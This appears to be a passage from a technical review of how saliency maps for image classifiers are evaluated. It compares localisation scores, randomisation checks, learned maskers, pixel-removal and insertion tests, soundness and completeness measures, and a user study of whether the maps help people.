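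The rank correlation also misses some of the similarity that remains between maps when the network's weights change. KernelSHAP divides the picture into patches before it runs the network, so the patch borders follow the edges in the picture regardless of the weights. When the researchers compared the directions of edges in the maps instead of the pixel rankings, KernelSHAP's correlation was 0.867. Patches that follow an object's outline also make it easier for a map to match a mask.

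The test also has flaws. According to *Playing the network backward*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that the similarity between maps can stay deceptively high after the classifier's weights are randomised, because some of the maps' structure comes from the picture. Suppose a 4×4 image is black except for a 2×2 fish, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Each pixel's exact contribution is its weight times its value, so the twelve black pixels contribute zero whatever the weights are. New random weights reorder the four fish pixels but leave the black ones at the bottom, so the rank correlation between the two maps is about 0.97 on average, even though each map is exactly right about its own classifier.

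Both maps in this example also have a perfect energy share, so we can't tell from the score what the first classifier learned. Researchers could check for this problem by scoring the randomised network's maps against the same boxes. If the score hardly drops, it depends mostly on the picture.

The randomisation of ViT-B/16 was also incomplete. The normalisation layers and the part of each attention layer that determines which positions exchange information kept their trained values, which may explain some of the similarity. The researchers also compared the routes that importance takes through the network, and these changed about as much as they would between two unrelated random networks, even where the maps looked alike. The Routing Game's calculation therefore depends on the learned weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the method adds up all the routes that end at each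 pixel. The researchers still count this as a failure because the user sees only the map.

### Networks trained to draw the map

Some methods train a second network, called a masker, to produce the map. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, built a small masker that takes the classifier's internal activations as input. They trained it to select a region that was enough for the classifier to classify the image, and whose removal left the classifier's prediction uncertain. Training used no boxes, but they chose the best design by its localisation error on 50,000 held-out images with boxes.

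They trained one version of the masker against a single fixed classifier. For the other, they followed an idea from Żołna and colleagues and kept training the classifier on masked images, saving copies along the way, and trained the masker against a pool of 30 copies. The first version is trained to find what one classifier uses, and the second to find whatever any classifier could use. The table gives their results on the held-out images. Dabkowski and Gal proposed the crop score, which is based on classifying the region inside the map's box again. Lower is better in both columns.

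| Masker trained against | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier | 35.7% | 0.07 |
| A pool of classifiers | 33.4% | 0.13 |

Training the masker against the pool gives better boxes but a worse crop score, and only the crop score depends on a classifier's output. The difference in crop score is small, equivalent to making the crop about 6% smaller. The localisation gap is larger on ImageNet's own validation images, where the final versions had errors of 35.8% with the pool and 39.7% without it. Phang and colleagues warn that the masker trained against the pool, despite its better boxes, may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

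A masker also needs little training. When trained on ten images per class without boxes, it had an error of 38.5%. That was 0.7 points more than with the full training set and equally short training, and 2.7 points more than for the fully trained masker. The variety of classes mattered more than the number of images, since ten images from each of 1,000 classes worked better than 125 images from each of 100 classes.

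The likely reason is that the classifier has already done most of the processing needed to find the object. A masker that used only the last of the classifier's five blocks had an error of 35.2% on the held-out images, compared with 71.9% for one that used only the first block. The late layers evidently contain enough information to find the object, but this does not show how much each part of the object contributed to the prediction.

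Both maskers passed the randomisation test and a retraining test. The retraining test removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what remains. If the map found the important pixels, the new classifier should be much less accurate, and it was. But a masker could pass both tests even if it had only learned to find objects. Randomising the classifier scrambles the activations that the masker takes as input, so its maps would still change. Removing the objects from the training images would make almost any new classifier less accurate.

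The masker trained against the pool has another weakness, which appears in pictures with two kinds of object. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, ran it on photographs containing both elephants and zebras. It produced one mask covering both animals, because it does not take the class to explain as an input. On a typical ImageNet photograph with one labelled object, its mask would fit the box well, so the box score would not reveal this fault.

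### The 2026 comparison of localisation and faithfulness

*Playing the network backward* also provides the most detailed evidence on whether localisation and faithfulness go together. The researchers used ImageNet-S masks instead of boxes to avoid rewarding saliency on the background. They took 50 classes, used one image per class to choose each method's settings, and tested on the remaining 565 images.

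They chose the settings twice, once for the best combined rank on three localisation scores (the energy share, the pointing game and the share of the 1,000 highest-valued pixels that lie in the mask) and once for the best combined rank on three removal tests. One of the removal tests, pixel flipping, is a deletion test that fills the gaps with the image's average colour and records the class's raw score before softmax. The table gives the average raw score over the first fifth of the deletion process, and lower is better.

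| Method on ViT-B/16 | Settings chosen for | Energy share | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game | Localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| Routing Game | Removal tests | 0.549 | 6.78 |
| AttnLRP | Localisation | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| AttnLRP | Removal tests | 0.629 | 6.12 |
| LRP-γ | Localisation | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| LRP-γ | Removal tests | 0.614 | 6.40 |
| KernelSHAP | Fixed | 0.565 | 7.50 |
| Input gradient | Fixed | 0.411 | 8.08 |

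With settings chosen for localisation, the Routing Game beats the best established methods by 0.067 on the energy share. Its pixel-flipping score is 1.05 worse than AttnLRP's, which is nearly two thirds of the gap between AttnLRP and the plain gradient. Both differences are far too large to be noise. Even with settings chosen for the removal tests, the Routing Game scores worse on them than AttnLRP.

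The localisation lead also comes partly from tuning. The researchers tried 672 combinations of settings for the Routing Game on this network and at most 54 for any established method. The lead still held on PASCAL VOC, where they reused the Routing Game's settings but tuned the other methods afresh. The Routing Game's energy share was 0.459, against 0.413 for the next best method. Its pixel-flipping score was again worse than AttnLRP's, at 3.06 against 2.31.

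One setting, the temperature, shows how the trade-off arises. A low temperature sends most of the importance along the strongest connections and gives a sharp map, while a high one spreads it out. The researchers varied the temperature and left everything else as it was:

| Temperature | Energy share | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 7.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 7.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 6.97 |
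| 1.0 | 0.461 | 7.42 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the map fit the object less well but rank the pixels better. Above 0.7, both scores get worse. The researchers suggest that sharper maps can leave out evidence outside the mask that the network used. Sharp maps are also less stable. The worst of 50 small random changes to a picture altered the map tuned for localisation by 73% of its size on average, compared with 17% for the default map.

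The localisation scores do not agree with one another either. KernelSHAP had the highest pointing-game score, 96.1%, but only a middling energy share. Its pointing-game score depends on Quantus's lenient rule for ties. About 1,000 pixels typically share the highest value in a KernelSHAP map, and when the researchers drew one of them at random, the score fell to 83.3%, behind LRP-γ with 87.3%. They also averaged every map over the same 16×16-pixel cells, which removes the advantage of coarse maps, and LRP-γ then led KernelSHAP by 96.8% to 90.3%.

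Better localisation does not always come with a worse pixel-flipping score. On the convolutional network VGG-16, the LRP-γ settings chosen for the removal tests were better on both measures, with an energy share of 0.615 instead of 0.601 and a pixel-flipping score of 7.89 instead of 10.07. On ResNet-50, the two versions of the Routing Game had almost the same pixel-flipping score (4.70 and 4.74) but energy shares of 0.719 and 0.674.

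The paper does not report how closely the two kinds of score agree across methods, but this can be calculated from its tables. The next table gives the rank correlation between each method's energy share and its result on two removal tests. The patch test adds up the map's values in squares of 39×39 pixels and removes whole squares. A correlation of 1 would mean the methods with the highest energy share also do best on the removal test. The calculation covers only the established methods, with settings chosen for localisation where there was a choice.

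| Network | Methods | Energy share and pixel flipping | Energy share and patch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | −0.18 | 0.41 |

These correlations are imprecise because they cover so few methods. On ViT-B/16, methods that localise well tend to do well on both removal tests. Adding the Routing Game and a variant that averages over many altered copies of the image lowers the first correlation from 0.79 to 0.54. Localisation is therefore a reasonable guide to how the older methods do on these tests, but a worse guide for methods designed with localisation in mind.

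On the two convolutional networks, whether high box scores go with faithful maps depends on the removal test. Grad-CAM and its relatives have good energy shares on ResNet-50 but the worst pixel-flipping scores. Their maps are coarse, so pixel flipping removes one compact blob. With a finely detailed map, it removes scattered pixels, which probably damages more of the image's features early on. The patch test removes squares of the same size for every method, and Grad-CAM ranks third of eleven on it. Much of the apparent conflict between localisation and faithfulness on these networks may therefore come from the size of the pieces each test removes.

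### Are the removal tests more reliable?

When a map has a good box score and a poor removal score, the result counts against the box only if the removal test is sound. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined such tests on CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network with an accuracy of 86% and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods and an edge detector. They then removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability:

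$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Here $f$ is the probability, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the total number of removals. A good map should give a large value when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and a small value when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first.

They wanted to know whether the test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, and measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychology for agreement between raters:

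$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means there is no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, with the edge detector included, which was easy to rank because it consistently did badly. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37. When they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's average colour, alpha for the same test was 0.13.

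An average can be useful even when agreement between images is low. Over 10,000 images, the averages had very narrow confidence intervals, so the ranking of methods on this network was not due to sampling error. But the average is little help in deciding which of two maps to trust for one image. Box scores may have the same problem, since a pointing-game result for a single image is only a hit or a miss.

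A different problem with the averages was that they depended on the order in which pixels were removed and the colours that replaced them. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the average colour as the fill, and SHAP, a method related to KernelSHAP, did best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the ranking roughly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the same backward rule as Excitation Backprop, did best, and gradient × input did worst.

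Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives low values to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas with a flat colour removes little that the network needs. Second, gradient × input and SHAP give negative values to pixels they treat as evidence against the class, so these pixels are removed first when removal starts from the lowest values. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing those pixels could hardly raise its confidence. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than a random order.

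They tested one network and say their results show only that such metrics can be unreliable. A later experiment on CIFAR-10, with a much deeper network, suggests that other networks have the problem too. Gupta and colleagues scored several maps on 1,600 correctly classified images and included a random ranking as a control. They found the learned masks by searching for pixels that keep the class probability high when another picture fills the rest of the image. Smoothing penalises masks with many scattered pixels. The insertion test starts from a grey image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

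| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Crop score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask, smoothed | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask, not smoothed | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The random ranking has the best deletion score, 0.26, so by this test every saliency method is worse than guessing. Scattered grey pixels probably break up a 32×32 picture faster than losing any one region does. The random ranking also scores 0.26 in the other test, where that is a very poor result. The two scores are equal because removing a random set of pixels is the same as keeping a random set.

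The crop score does not distinguish between the maps. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar tie on cropped ImageNet photographs and attributed it to coarse thresholds. If the chosen threshold keeps nearly the whole image for every method, the score measures only the classifier's confidence on the full image.

The insertion test does separate them, but a mask can do well on it merely because the position of the grey pixels acts as a signal to the network. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. Gupta and colleagues found a mask that raised the average probability of "frog" during insertion to about 0.71, although every pixel it restored came from that picture.

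To catch this, they propose computing a map for every label and comparing two numbers: the probability $f$ that the network gives the label on the full image, and the average probability $g$ during insertion. Leaving out small cutoffs for very low probabilities, the two scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g}{f},\ 1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f}{g},\ 1\right)$$

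A map has low completeness if it leaves out evidence for a label that the network supports, and low soundness if it makes a label look better supported than it is. For one ImageNet photograph, the network gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13, but a lightly smoothed mask reached 0.29 in the insertion test, so its soundness was 0.13 / 0.29, or about 0.44.

On CIFAR-10, the masks without smoothing scored best on the insertion test, but their low soundness means they could also most easily support a wrong label. They had a completeness of 0.92 and a soundness of 0.17, compared with 0.77 and 0.57 for the masks with the strongest smoothing.

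A method can also score well on soundness by ignoring the label. The masker from Phang and colleagues scored 0.84 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet because it returns the same mask for every label, and so never selects pixels to support a wrong one. On the same images, a blob in the centre of the picture got an insertion score of 0.74, equal to that of Gupta and colleagues' own method. Tests that need no boxes can therefore still reward a map for marking the centre, where photographers tend to put their subjects.

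A poor removal score is therefore weak evidence against a map unless it stays poor with different fillings and patch sizes and the test ranks the map sensibly against a random control. The comparison on ViT-B/16 meets part of this standard. The Routing Game tuned for localisation did worse than AttnLRP and LRP-γ on both pixel flipping and the patch test, but both tests used only the average colour as filling.

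### Whether the maps help people

A map could explain the network imperfectly and still be useful to the person looking at it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested this by having people classify images with the help of an AI system and its saliency maps. One task used ImageNet and the other Stanford Dogs, a dataset for telling dog breeds apart. The images included ordinary photographs and adversarial ones, altered to fool the classifier.

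Overall, saliency maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar images from the training set. On the dog breeds, people working with the AI and its saliency maps did worse than the AI alone. This can happen if people overrule correct predictions more often than they catch wrong ones.

A good box score would not necessarily have prevented this. To tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, a person needs to know which features separate the two breeds and whether the classifier used them. A map that covers the dog fits the box equally well whether the predicted breed is right or wrong, so it gives the person no reason to choose one breed over the other. The nearest training images at least show what the classifier's categories look like.

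Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for saliency maps correlated poorly with how well people and the AI did together, so the method with the best score may not be the one that helps people most. Their tasks involved classifying images, and the result might differ for a developer looking for faults in a network. *AttributionLab* accepts that inspecting maps by eye is useful for debugging, despite the risk of confirmation bias.

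The 2026 comparison did not involve users, and *Playing the network backward* leaves open whether better scores lead to better results in practice. Researchers could test this directly using the paper's two sets of settings for the Routing Game. One group of people would see maps tuned for localisation and another would see maps tuned for the removal tests, for the same network and photographs. Researchers could then compare how often each group notices that the classifier is wrong.
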